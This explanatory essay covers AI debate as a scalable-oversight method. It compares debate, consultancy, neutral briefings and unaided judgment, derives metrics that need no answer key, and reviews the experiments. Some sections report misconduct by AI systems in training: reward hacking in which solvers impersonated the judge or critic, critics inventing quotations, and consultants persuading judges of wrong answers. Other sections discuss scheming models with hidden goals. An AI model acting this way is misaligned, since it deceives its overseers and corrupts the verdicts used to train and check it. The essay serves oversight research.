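# Comparing AI debate verdicts against consultancy, neutral briefings and unaided judgment

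## What is compared, and why do without an answer key?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI model, who picks an answer. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do. The need for it comes from training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

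The problem is worst where nobody agrees what a good answer looks like. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is estimating, before release, how likely a new AI system is to be covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody can measure that directly, because it would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching. They also argue that when developers optimise for reviewers' approval, the remaining errors collect where reviewers are least likely to look.

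In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two agents state answers, then take turns making short statements, each trying to win the judge's verdict. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which they treated as a question for experiment.

Most of the experiments since then have used questions with an answer key, an independent record of the correct answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments with human debaters and human judges, describes a problem with this. People want debate for questions that have no other source of truth, because with such a source they could train a model on it directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. The article recommends starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and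 the judge does not, then moving to harder and more value-laden questions. Eventually the experimenters will not know the answers either, but they can still put the same question to judges with different kinds of help and compare the verdicts.

### Four ways to put a question to a judge

In an invented example, a city is considering a charge on drivers who enter its centre. Many residents, none of them transport specialists, will act as judges and vote yes or no. An experimenter can put the question to them in four ways.

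The simplest is **unaided judgment**. The judge sees only the question and the two possible answers, and picks one as the verdict. Often the judge also gives a credence, the probability he or she puts on an answer. With no arguments or briefing to read, the judge relies on what he or she already knows or believes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models), call this direct question-answering. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call it the naive judge, and ran it partly to find out whether the material was already in the training data of the AI models that served as judges. Unaided judgment doesn't require a separate group of judges. Two studies had each judge record an answer and a confidence rating before any argument appeared,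 and again afterwards: Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

In **consultancy**, which Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge deals with a single advocate. The experimenter picks one of the two answers at random and tells an AI system (the consultant) to argue for it. The consultant and judge then take turns, with the judge asking questions and the consultant choosing which evidence to present and which to withhold. The consultant tries to win the judge's vote for its assigned answer. In the city case, this requires two groups of residents, one that talks to a consultant arguing for the charge and one that talks to a consultant arguing against it.

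In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. This is closer to ordinary use, where the model's position isn't assigned at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

A **neutral briefing** is a balanced summary of the evidence and arguments by an author with no side to defend. The author still chooses what to include and how much to emphasise it but, unlike a consultant, aims to help the reader understand the issue, however the reader then votes. Of the four methods, the briefing is the only one that the standard experiments do not include. Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols, and none was a briefing. In the closest one, the judge read the whole article that the debaters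 were quoting from. That article is the raw evidence rather than a summary of it, and no single such article exists for a question such as the city charge.

In **debate**, the judge reads two advocates who can answer each other. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Both wrote at the same time in each round, seeing only the earlier rounds, so neither had the last word. The debaters choose what the judge sees, but they have opposite goals, so if one leaves out an inconvenient fact, the other has a reason to mention it. Neither has the goal of informing the judge. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, which used both human and AI debaters, a debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, whether or not the answer was correct. If the judge ended at 50%, both debaters scored −1. If the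 judge ended at 90% for one answer, the debater defending it scored about −0.15 and the other about −3.3.

The amount of text the judge reads affects every comparison among these conditions. Two debaters can easily produce twice as much text as one consultant, and a judge might do better after a debate simply from having read more. Michael and colleagues therefore doubled the consultant's length limit, and Khan and colleagues capped the transcript at 900 words for both debate and consultancy. A fair briefing on the city charge would need a similar limit.

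### Facts nobody can check yet, and questions of value

A controversial question can still have an answer key. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited half their judges from people sceptical of the scientific mainstream. The judges disagreed, but experts had already checked each claim against journal articles, so the researchers could score every verdict. Questions without a key seem to fall into two classes, and "better oversight" means something different in each.

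Some questions have a correct answer that nobody can check yet. One is when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can evaluate forecasters' track records on this question, because the event has not happened. Another is whether a particular AI system is hiding a goal of its own. For such questions, as in any scored experiment, better oversight means fewer wrong verdicts or more accurate credences. Someone may be able to score them one day, though perhaps too late for the results to be useful.

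Other questions depend on values. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They ran debates and consultancies on the 145 for which the AI models' own stances stayed the same when the questions were reworded. They said they could not compute judge accuracy, so they counted how often each side won.

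*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers a candidate standard for what counts as an error on such a question, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It is the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, had as long as they liked to think, and had their biases pointed out and avoided them. On this standard, better oversight means a verdict closer to the one the judge would hold when well informed. The standard belongs to the individual judge, so the same debate could serve two residents well even if they voted opposite ways on the city charge. The paper predicts that such disagreements will persist and questions whether the idea is well defined for real people. Nobody has ever observed a person in reflective equilibrium, so the standard can define the goal but can't serve as an answer key.

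Many real questions belong to both classes. How much the charge would reduce traffic is a matter of fact, and a city that introduces it will find out. But traffic data cannot settle how to weigh cleaner air against the burden on a night-shift worker with no bus home. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that facts and values are too entangled to separate cleanly, and the 2025 dataset supports this. One of its sources, a collection of contentious opinion questions, includes whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, which looks much more like a forecast than a preference. Calling a question subjective therefore does not settle which of the two standards applies to it.

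### Scores with no correct answer in the formula

With an answer key, scoring is simple. If *vᵢ* is the verdict on question *i* and *tᵢ* the correct answer, then over *N* questions

accuracy = (number of questions on which *vᵢ* = *tᵢ*) / *N*.

Carro and colleagues had an answer key in their 2026 study, so they could report that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Without the key, the same verdicts would show only how many judges changed their answers, and in which direction.

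Without an answer key, an experimenter loses a way to motivate judges as well as a way to score them. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by the logarithm of the probability they had put on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. This gave the judges a reason to report honest credences and to stop once they had heard enough. Nobody can compute that score for the city charge, so an experimenter cannot reward residents for being right and has to hope that they take care for other reasons.

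A **relative metric** is a quantity computed from verdicts in several conditions, with no *tᵢ* anywhere in the formula. Write *y* for the share of judges who vote yes, with a subscript for the condition. The simplest relative metric is then a difference such as

*y*(debate) − *y*(unaided).

The difference from the unaided verdict is the movement. Averages and ratios of such shares also qualify, as do differences between average credences.

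Researchers already use measures that need no answer key within single conditions. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer. They make the two debaters swap sides and average the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others. If the average is above one half, that debater is the more persuasive of the two. They designed the measure for settings without a key but tested it on reading-comprehension questions that had one, about stories the judge could not see, so they could compare persuasiveness with the judge's accuracy. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Without the key, nobody could have told that the measure tracked better judging in debate and worse judging in consultancy, which is a reason not to infer the quality of a judgment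 directly from any number of this type.

Sometimes, though, experimenters who don't know the right answer know something else that lets them compare methods. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning them names that sounded White or African American. Otherwise identical résumés drew replies at different rates. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. If judges showed a smaller gap between the two sets of names after a debate than they did unaided, that would count as an improvement. Irving and colleagues suggested a similar test for moral questions, which would take a domain where people's isolated answers are prone to bias and look at how the bias changes as the debate gets longer. In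 both cases, interpreting the difference requires a premise from outside the data, such as that names are irrelevant, and someone has to be willing to defend that premise.

### The city charge in numbers

The case and the figures below are invented. The experimenter randomly assigns residents to five groups, because consultancy needs two, and each resident votes once.

| What the judges had before voting | Share voting yes | Movement from unaided (points) |
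|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 50% | – |
| A consultant for the charge | 74% | +24 |
| A consultant against the charge | 30% | −20 |
| A neutral briefing | 58% | +8 |
| A debate | 60% | +10 |

The two consultancy groups differ by 44 points, a gap called the advocate effect. Debate is usually scored against consultancy, and the natural figure for that comparison is the average of the two consultancy groups, 52%. The debate group is 8 points above that average, 14 points below the residents who heard only the case for the charge, and 30 points above those who heard only the case against. The debate and briefing groups differ by 2 points.

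Because the experimenter assigned the groups at random, differences this large in big groups reflect what the residents read and heard rather than who they were. The 2-point difference is harder to distinguish from chance. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, each group would need roughly 4,800 residents for a gap of that size to be two standard errors from zero. Separate groups also show only net change, and a net change of 10 points can hide many switches in both directions. If the same residents had voted before and after the debate, the experimenter could have counted the switches each way.

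The percentages don't show what caused the 10-point difference. Some residents may have changed their minds because they learned from the debate how the city would spend the money, or the system arguing for the charge may just have written better. The debate group would be at 60% in either case.

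## Does beating a single advocate show that debate is good oversight?

Nobody can say whether the residents who read the debate on the city charge voted better than those who talked to a consultant. Experimenters can make that comparison when they use questions with known answers, and since 2023 the usual test of debate has been whether judges pick the right answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy. They usually do, but how much credit debate deserves for this depends on how well a consultancy informs a judge. An obvious reason to expect a consultancy to inform a judge badly is that a randomly assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

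### How consultancy became the usual comparison

Michael and colleagues used hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The advocates could read the story. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they revealed, which the software marked as genuine. General knowledge helped little with invented stories, and in 91% of debates the judge started with a credence between 45% and 55%. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debating team.

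Judges reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4 for the consultancies. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because they developed the consultancy condition only in June 2023, four months after the first debates, and the mix of participants changed over that period.

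The researchers deliberately assigned the consultant's answer at random. A consultant told to defend a wrong answer represents the worst case of a model that RLHF has taught only to sound truthful. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls consultancy the stand-in for RLHF. Random assignment also gives debate and consultancy the same baseline, since a judge who learns nothing will be right half the time under either.

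Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. In the consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended a wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

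Khan and colleagues used the same kind of story questions, with AI advocates throughout, and made the advocates more persuasive by best-of-N sampling. The advocate model writes N versions of an argument, and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade a judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate and N set to 16, human judges were much more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the gap was larger for AI judges. Letting the human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

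| Advocates and judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advocates, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 advocates, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo advocates, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo advocates, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Both experiments hid a text from the judge, but a person can know less than an AI system in other ways too. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the advocates could read an article that the judge could not. In five, including mathematics and logic, everyone had the same information, and the ninth added images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and four models acted as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5.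 Debate outperformed consultancy across the tasks.

### Why the bar is low

The scoring of consultancy explains a good deal of this. Let *a* be the share of judges who side with the consultant when it defends the right answer, and *b* the share who side with it when it defends the wrong one. Each case comes up half the time, so

consultancy accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

In the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges accepted a dishonest consultant's answer 40% of the time (*b*) and were right 74% of the time overall. If the assignments split evenly, judges accepted an honest consultant's answer about 88% of the time (*a*), so they did about as well as judges who watched a debate. Consultancy's lower overall accuracy came from the sessions with dishonest consultants. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge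 had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a reason to supply that evidence.

Debate's advantage over a single advocate is real, but it may have little to do with debaters answering each other. Roger (2024) observes in the forum post *Open consultancy* that consultancy resembles a one-round debate with one side removed at random. If so, judges might do better after a debate only because they have heard both cases.

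We can roughly estimate how large that effect could be with a model of noisy arguments from the same post. Suppose the force of an argument on the judge averages +*ε* for right answers and −*ε* for wrong ones, and each argument's force varies independently around its average with standard deviation *σ*. A judge who hears one consultant and believes any argument with a force above zero will be right with probability Φ(*ε*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge who hears both arguments, without any rebuttals, and picks the stronger will be right with probability Φ(√2·*ε*/*σ*).

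Michael and colleagues measured 74% accuracy for human consultancy and 84% for debate. Starting from the 74%, the model predicts 82% for a judge who hears both sides. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate, and the model predicts 86%. If the model's assumptions hold, a judge would gain most of debate's ten-point lead in both experiments from two separate one-sided cases. The assumptions are crude (for example, every question is equally hard), so this shows only that the lead could have arisen without any rebuttal. Double consultancy, in which the judge reads both one-sided cases and nothing else, tests this directly.

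The model fails for Khan and colleagues' AI judges. It predicts that accuracy rises from 54% in consultancy to 56% in debate, but the measured figure for debate was 76%. Either rebuttal or the judges' gullibility could explain the difference. A judge who believes nearly every consultant has *a* and *b* both close to 100%, so it scores close to 50% in consultancy, even if it could pick the better argument in a debate, where it cannot believe both sides.

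Kenton and colleagues say much the same about their own result. They find it encouraging that debate beats consultancy, but think consultancy is probably "a weak baseline to beat" because a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends. They would have counted it as strong evidence if debate had significantly beaten unaided judgment and, on the tasks with an article, matched a judge who had read it, but debate did neither.

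The details depend on the task and the judge. Where the advocates had an article to quote from, every judge except Gemma 7B did better after a debate than unaided, though worse than when it read the article for itself. Where everyone had the same information, the four judges split:

- Gemma 7B was more accurate unaided.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
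- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself, was less accurate after a debate.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates, and point out that Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. The middle two judges are therefore the best guide to oversight by a weaker judge, and debate seemed to help them slightly or not at all. The researchers remain optimistic for two reasons. They only prompted their models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them. Developers also mostly tune language models to answer questions directly, so the judges may have had little practice at weighing a debate.

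The large lead over unaided judgment that Khan and colleagues found is less surprising given that their unaided judges were guessing about a story they had never seen, so almost any genuine quotation would have helped. Carro and colleagues hid no text in their 2026 study. Their debaters argued about little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert human judges. Accuracy rose to 57.6% after debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. After a debate, judges still got more than four in ten verdicts wrong, which a comparison with consultancy alone would not show.

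### Letting the consultant choose its side

Roger argues that researchers should replace ordinary consultancy with open consultancy. In open consultancy, the model chooses a side during training and writes a justification for it. The judge then states how likely that side is to be right, and this probability becomes the model's reward. After training, the developer takes the side the model picks as the final answer, without using a judge.

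This looks reckless if the model might be scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative. Let *c*₊ and *c*₋ be how convincing the judge would find the best case for the right answer and for the wrong answer, respectively. Roger argues that if *c*₊ is larger than *c*₋ and the model knows it, training for convincingness pushes the model towards the right answer, whatever its other goals.

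Open consultancy can even beat debate on these terms. In the model of noisy arguments, if the truth's average advantage *ε* is a tenth of *σ*, a judge who compares two arguments is right only 56% of the time. But an open consultant that can't predict the noise, and knows that true answers convince slightly more often, will choose the true answer every time. Roger admits that these assumptions are somewhat unrealistic, but another of his examples is closer to practice. In it, only a long calculation can settle a mathematical claim. An advocate with an assigned side has reason to avoid the calculation, because half the time the result would refute its side, whereas an open consultant can calculate first and then choose a side. Roger put a 70% probability on trained open consultancy beating both debate and ordinary consultancy on the QuALITY questions.

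In a reply under the post, Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 experiments, rejects the assumption that an argument is equally convincing under every method. He says he can produce plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge's credences in the two sides must add up to one, so the judge has to weigh the arguments against each other. In consultancy, both arguments can score highly, so there is no reason to expect *c*₊ to exceed *c*₋. If the wrong case is more convincing, a scheming model can choose it every time. Ordinary consultancy is then better than letting the model choose, because the coin toss forces it to defend the truth on half the questions.

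Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate for very capable systems, where the interaction between arguments often matters. But he said that only experiments could show when this begins. Khan thought open consultancy was the better baseline for AI control, a related field that studies how to use models safely even if they are scheming.

In another reply, a researcher who worked on the original debate and consultancy experiments defends the coin toss as a measurement tool that was never intended for practical use. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it scores 90% without supervising anything. With a coin toss, that judge would score only 50%, so any accuracy above that must come from the session. The researcher adds that a fair comparison with open consultancy would let a debater choose its side too. Roger accepted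 the coin toss as a way to debug debate. But he had been reading these papers to find the best way to use an untrusted expert, and the coin toss sets too easy a standard for that.

Kenton and colleagues tested both open versions using their existing sessions. For open consultancy, they selected the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they labelled the debater defending that answer the protagonist. The model's own choice was right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of those where everyone had the same information, and 71% of those with images.

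In open consultancy, judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it had chosen well or badly, so their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate they caught a wrong choice much more often, and did somewhat worse when the choice was right. The net effect depends on how often the model is right. If it is right on a share *q* of questions, debate improves overall accuracy only if

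(accuracy gained on wrong choices) / (accuracy lost on right choices) > *q* / (1 − *q*).

At 88% the gain has to be more than seven times the loss, at 84% more than five times, and at 71% about two and a half times. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the questions with an article, where the model was right most often. On the other two types, the strongest judge did about equally well under both.

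Overall accuracy may be the wrong thing to maximise, though. If the verdicts serve as a training signal, a judge who never notices a wrong answer will reinforce the model's mistakes, which does more harm than occasionally doubting a right answer. Kenton and colleagues favour open debate for this reason. In the discussion of their results, Roger objected that they had asked the judge for a verdict, whereas he had proposed trusting the consultant once training was over. He also objected that prompted models could not show which side a model trained to convince would choose. Furthermore, when a question has no answer key, nobody knows *q*, so nobody can work out whether the trade is worth making.

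*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a more recent experiment with stronger models, uses a baseline of roughly this kind, since the model picks its own solution. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, another criticises it, and a weaker judge sees the whole problem. The criticism raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, but did not raise it in the other two. Debate seemed to help where the critic was better than the unassisted judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

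### When consultancy gets worse and debate does not

Debate's lead over consultancy can grow even if debate doesn't improve, because judges may do worse after consultancies. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled human advocates, debate went from 2 points behind consultancy to 10 points ahead. Half of that change came from judges doing better after debates, and half from judges doing worse after consultancies.

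Khan and colleagues could follow the decline in more detail because best-of-N sampling let them increase persuasiveness in steps. As N rose, the consultants won over the judge more often, but they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, so *b* rose faster than *a* and accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room for selection to improve their defence of wrong ones. Under the formula, a consultant who always wins (*a* = *b* = 100%) leaves the judge with exactly 50% accuracy.

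Suppose that debate gives 75% accuracy both this year and next, while consultancy drops from 70% to 55%. Debate's lead grows from 5 points to 20, but its judges are no better informed. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate accuracy did rise as the debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker pattern in 2024. Stronger debaters were associated with slightly higher judge accuracy, but choosing the most persuasive of four drafts brought no significant gain. The lead alone doesn't show whether debate improved or consultancy got worse, so a report has to give each method's accuracy too.

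Without an answer key, the consultancy score becomes uninformative in a different way. If consultants on the city charge always persuaded their listeners, everyone who heard the case for it would vote yes and everyone who heard the case against it would vote no. The average of the two groups would be 50%, as it would for any other question put to the same consultants, whatever the right answer. The debate group's 60% would then be 10 points higher, but that gap would show only that a majority of the group had voted yes.

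### When the advocates train against the judge

In all the experiments described so far, the arguments came from people or from ready-made models prompted to argue. The original proposal was to train models on the judge's verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an early attempt at this, found that such training made judges more accurate, again on story questions with assigned sides.

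The best evidence on training so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. Its chronic problem is reward hacking, where the model learns to get high scores from the judge in ways unrelated to doing the task well. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to monitor it.

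In the baseline, the model writes a solution and its reward is the share of eight judge votes that accept it. Because the model chooses its own answer and is trained to convince the judge, this is very nearly Roger's open consultancy, and a harder baseline than a coin toss. In the debate version, a second copy of the model reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the solver's reward.

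The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's replies shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the true answers for much longer, and the solver kept its peak accuracy.

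The solver's peak accuracy was slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak with debate. A developer with an answer key could stop training the baseline when its accuracy peaked. Without a key, the developer can't tell when to stop, because only the reward is visible and it keeps rising after the peak.

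The figures pool only four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the researchers say their statistics overstate the certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two players stable. Slower learning alone might delay hacking, though it would not obviously explain a higher peak. Still, a side experiment gives some evidence against the suspicion that debate wins only because the judge has two things to compare. In it, the judge picked the better of two solutions from separate attempts, and the model learned to exploit that judge faster than one that saw a single solution.

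Debate had its own hacking problem. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but changing the critic's instructions did not. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for rejections, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critique offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and methods, debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players. They also warn that a critic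 limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable as training went on. Kenton and colleagues think the results differ because the model in the other experiment could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they believe this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by cutting its hidden reasoning short. Whatever the explanation, the experiment shows that a solver can improve while the verdicts on its work get worse, so someone who had only the verdicts would have missed the improvement.

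It is also unclear how much training the critic contributes. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by picking the most successful of many drafts. They found that extra rounds of debate reduced judge hacking where it occurred, but improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, fixed critics did no better than no critic. The two groups may disagree because full training, unlike selecting among drafts, can produce behaviour that the original model would hardly ever show.

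All these training experiments used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Kenton and colleagues expect value judgments to be harder, because an AI judge may struggle much more to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer. Their next steps include testing debate on such tasks.

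## What does it mean when the verdict follows the advocate?

On a question of value, an experimenter has no answer key for scoring verdicts, but can still check whether they depended on something irrelevant to the answer. Consultancy makes this easy, because a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues. In the invented city, 74% of residents voted for the charge when their consultant argued for it, and 30% did when their consultant argued against it. The coin toss has no bearing on whether the charge is a good one, so this 44-point gap, the advocate effect, implies a minimum rate of error, even though nobody knows which vote is right.

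### Why at least half the effect is error

Call the two answers A and B. Let *f* be the share of judges who pick A when the consultant argues for A, and *g* the share who pick A when the consultant argues for B. Then

advocate effect = *f* − *g*.

The effect is 0 if the consultant's side makes no difference to the votes, and 1 if every judge votes as the consultant asks. Suppose the consultant argues for each answer half the time. If A is correct, every vote for B is an error, so

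average error = ½(1 − *f*) + ½(1 − *g*) = ½(*f* − *g*) + (1 − *f*).

If B is correct, every vote for A is an error, so

average error = ½*f* + ½*g* = ½(*f* − *g*) + *g*.

Neither 1 − *f* nor *g* can be negative, so the average error is at least half the advocate effect, whichever answer is correct. For the city charge, that comes to 22%.

Each resident has a vote he or she would cast after hearing the case for the charge, and a vote he or she would cast after hearing the case against. If the two votes are the same, the resident could be right or wrong. If they differ, exactly one is right, and the coin toss determines which one the resident casts, so the resident is wrong half the time. At least 44% of residents must have votes that differ, or the two groups could not be 44 points apart.

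A simpler and stronger argument works for a single question with one right answer for everybody. Over both groups, 52% of residents voted yes and 48% voted no, so at least 48% were wrong. But that argument needs many judges on the same question, and most experiments have only a few judges per question. The advocate effect can be averaged over such questions, and it doesn't require everyone to share a right answer. If the standard is the verdict each resident would reach when well informed, right answers can differ between residents, but a resident whose vote depends on the coin still gets his or her own answer wrong half the time.

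A large effect does not prove that anyone lied. The consultant for the charge might truthfully describe cleaner air, and the consultant against it a night-shift worker with no bus home. Both groups would learn something, but they would still vote differently because each had heard only some of the relevant facts. The bound counts the resulting errors but does not distinguish those caused by missing information from those caused by clever rhetoric.

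In practice, an experimenter can get the effect from one number, the share of sessions in which the judge ends up siding with the consultant. When the sides are evenly assigned, that share equals ½ + ½(*f* − *g*), so

advocate effect = 2 × (share siding with the consultant) − 1,

and the minimum error is simply that share minus 50%.

### Consultants on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims has an answer key, so we can calculate the bound without the key and then compare it with the true error. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical ones. The researchers surveyed 650 people and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

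GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants. For each claim, it could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, some factual and some misinformation. The judges saw only what it quoted from these pages. Sessions lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions in both debates and consultancies. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' accuracy | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after |
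|---|---|---|
| All judges | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Debate's ten-point lead in final accuracy is statistically significant overall, but it comes mostly from the mainstream judges, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. Among the sceptical judges, the lead was 4.7 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Judges' confidence ratings matched their accuracy better after a debate and worse after a consultancy.

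The comparison wasn't randomised, though. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice as well as being selected for thoughtfulness. They started only about two points higher, which suggests that they didn't simply know more about COVID-19, but thoughtful people might still benefit more from any discussion. Carro and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each participant a single session, and they also found that accuracy rose after debate but not after consultancy.

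The advocate effect is calculated only from the consultancies, so the selection of judges for the debates doesn't affect it. Rahman and colleagues do not report the effect, but they list how often judges were right, split by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. All the figures in the next table are calculated from that list.

| Judges | Sided with the consultant | Advocate effect | Minimum error | Actual error |
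|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 327 of 448 (73%) | 0.46 | 23% | 40% |
| Mainstream | 178 of 227 (78%) | 0.57 | 28% | 44% |
| Sceptical | 149 of 221 (67%) | 0.35 | 17% | 36% |

Before the sessions, the judges' answers matched the consultant's side in 225 of 448 cases, or 50%, as expected from a coin toss. Afterwards they matched in 73%. Even without an answer key, this shows that at least 23% of the final verdicts were wrong, give or take about four points of sampling error (somewhat more, because each judge gave several verdicts). The mainstream judges followed their consultants more than the sceptics did, which might suggest that they also made more mistakes. They did, but the bound doesn't guarantee that judges who follow their consultants more will make more mistakes.

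The actual error was 40%, compared with the minimum of 23%. Judges sided with the consultant in 183 of the 218 sessions in which it was right (84%) and 144 of the 230 in which it was wrong (63%). They therefore rejected a consultant who was right 16% of the time, which is the leftover term (1 − *f* or *g*) in the two formulas for the average error. Adding this to the 23% gives 39%, and the remaining percentage point arises because the consultants were wrong slightly more than half the time. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which rejections were mistakes or how far the true error is above the minimum.

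If the two rates had been reversed, with judges siding with right consultants 63% of the time and with wrong ones 84%, they would still have sided with the consultant in about 73% of sessions. The advocate effect would have been the same, but the judges' accuracy would have been about 40% instead of 60%. Without an answer key, an experimenter can observe the sum of the two rates but not the difference between them, and accuracy depends on the difference.

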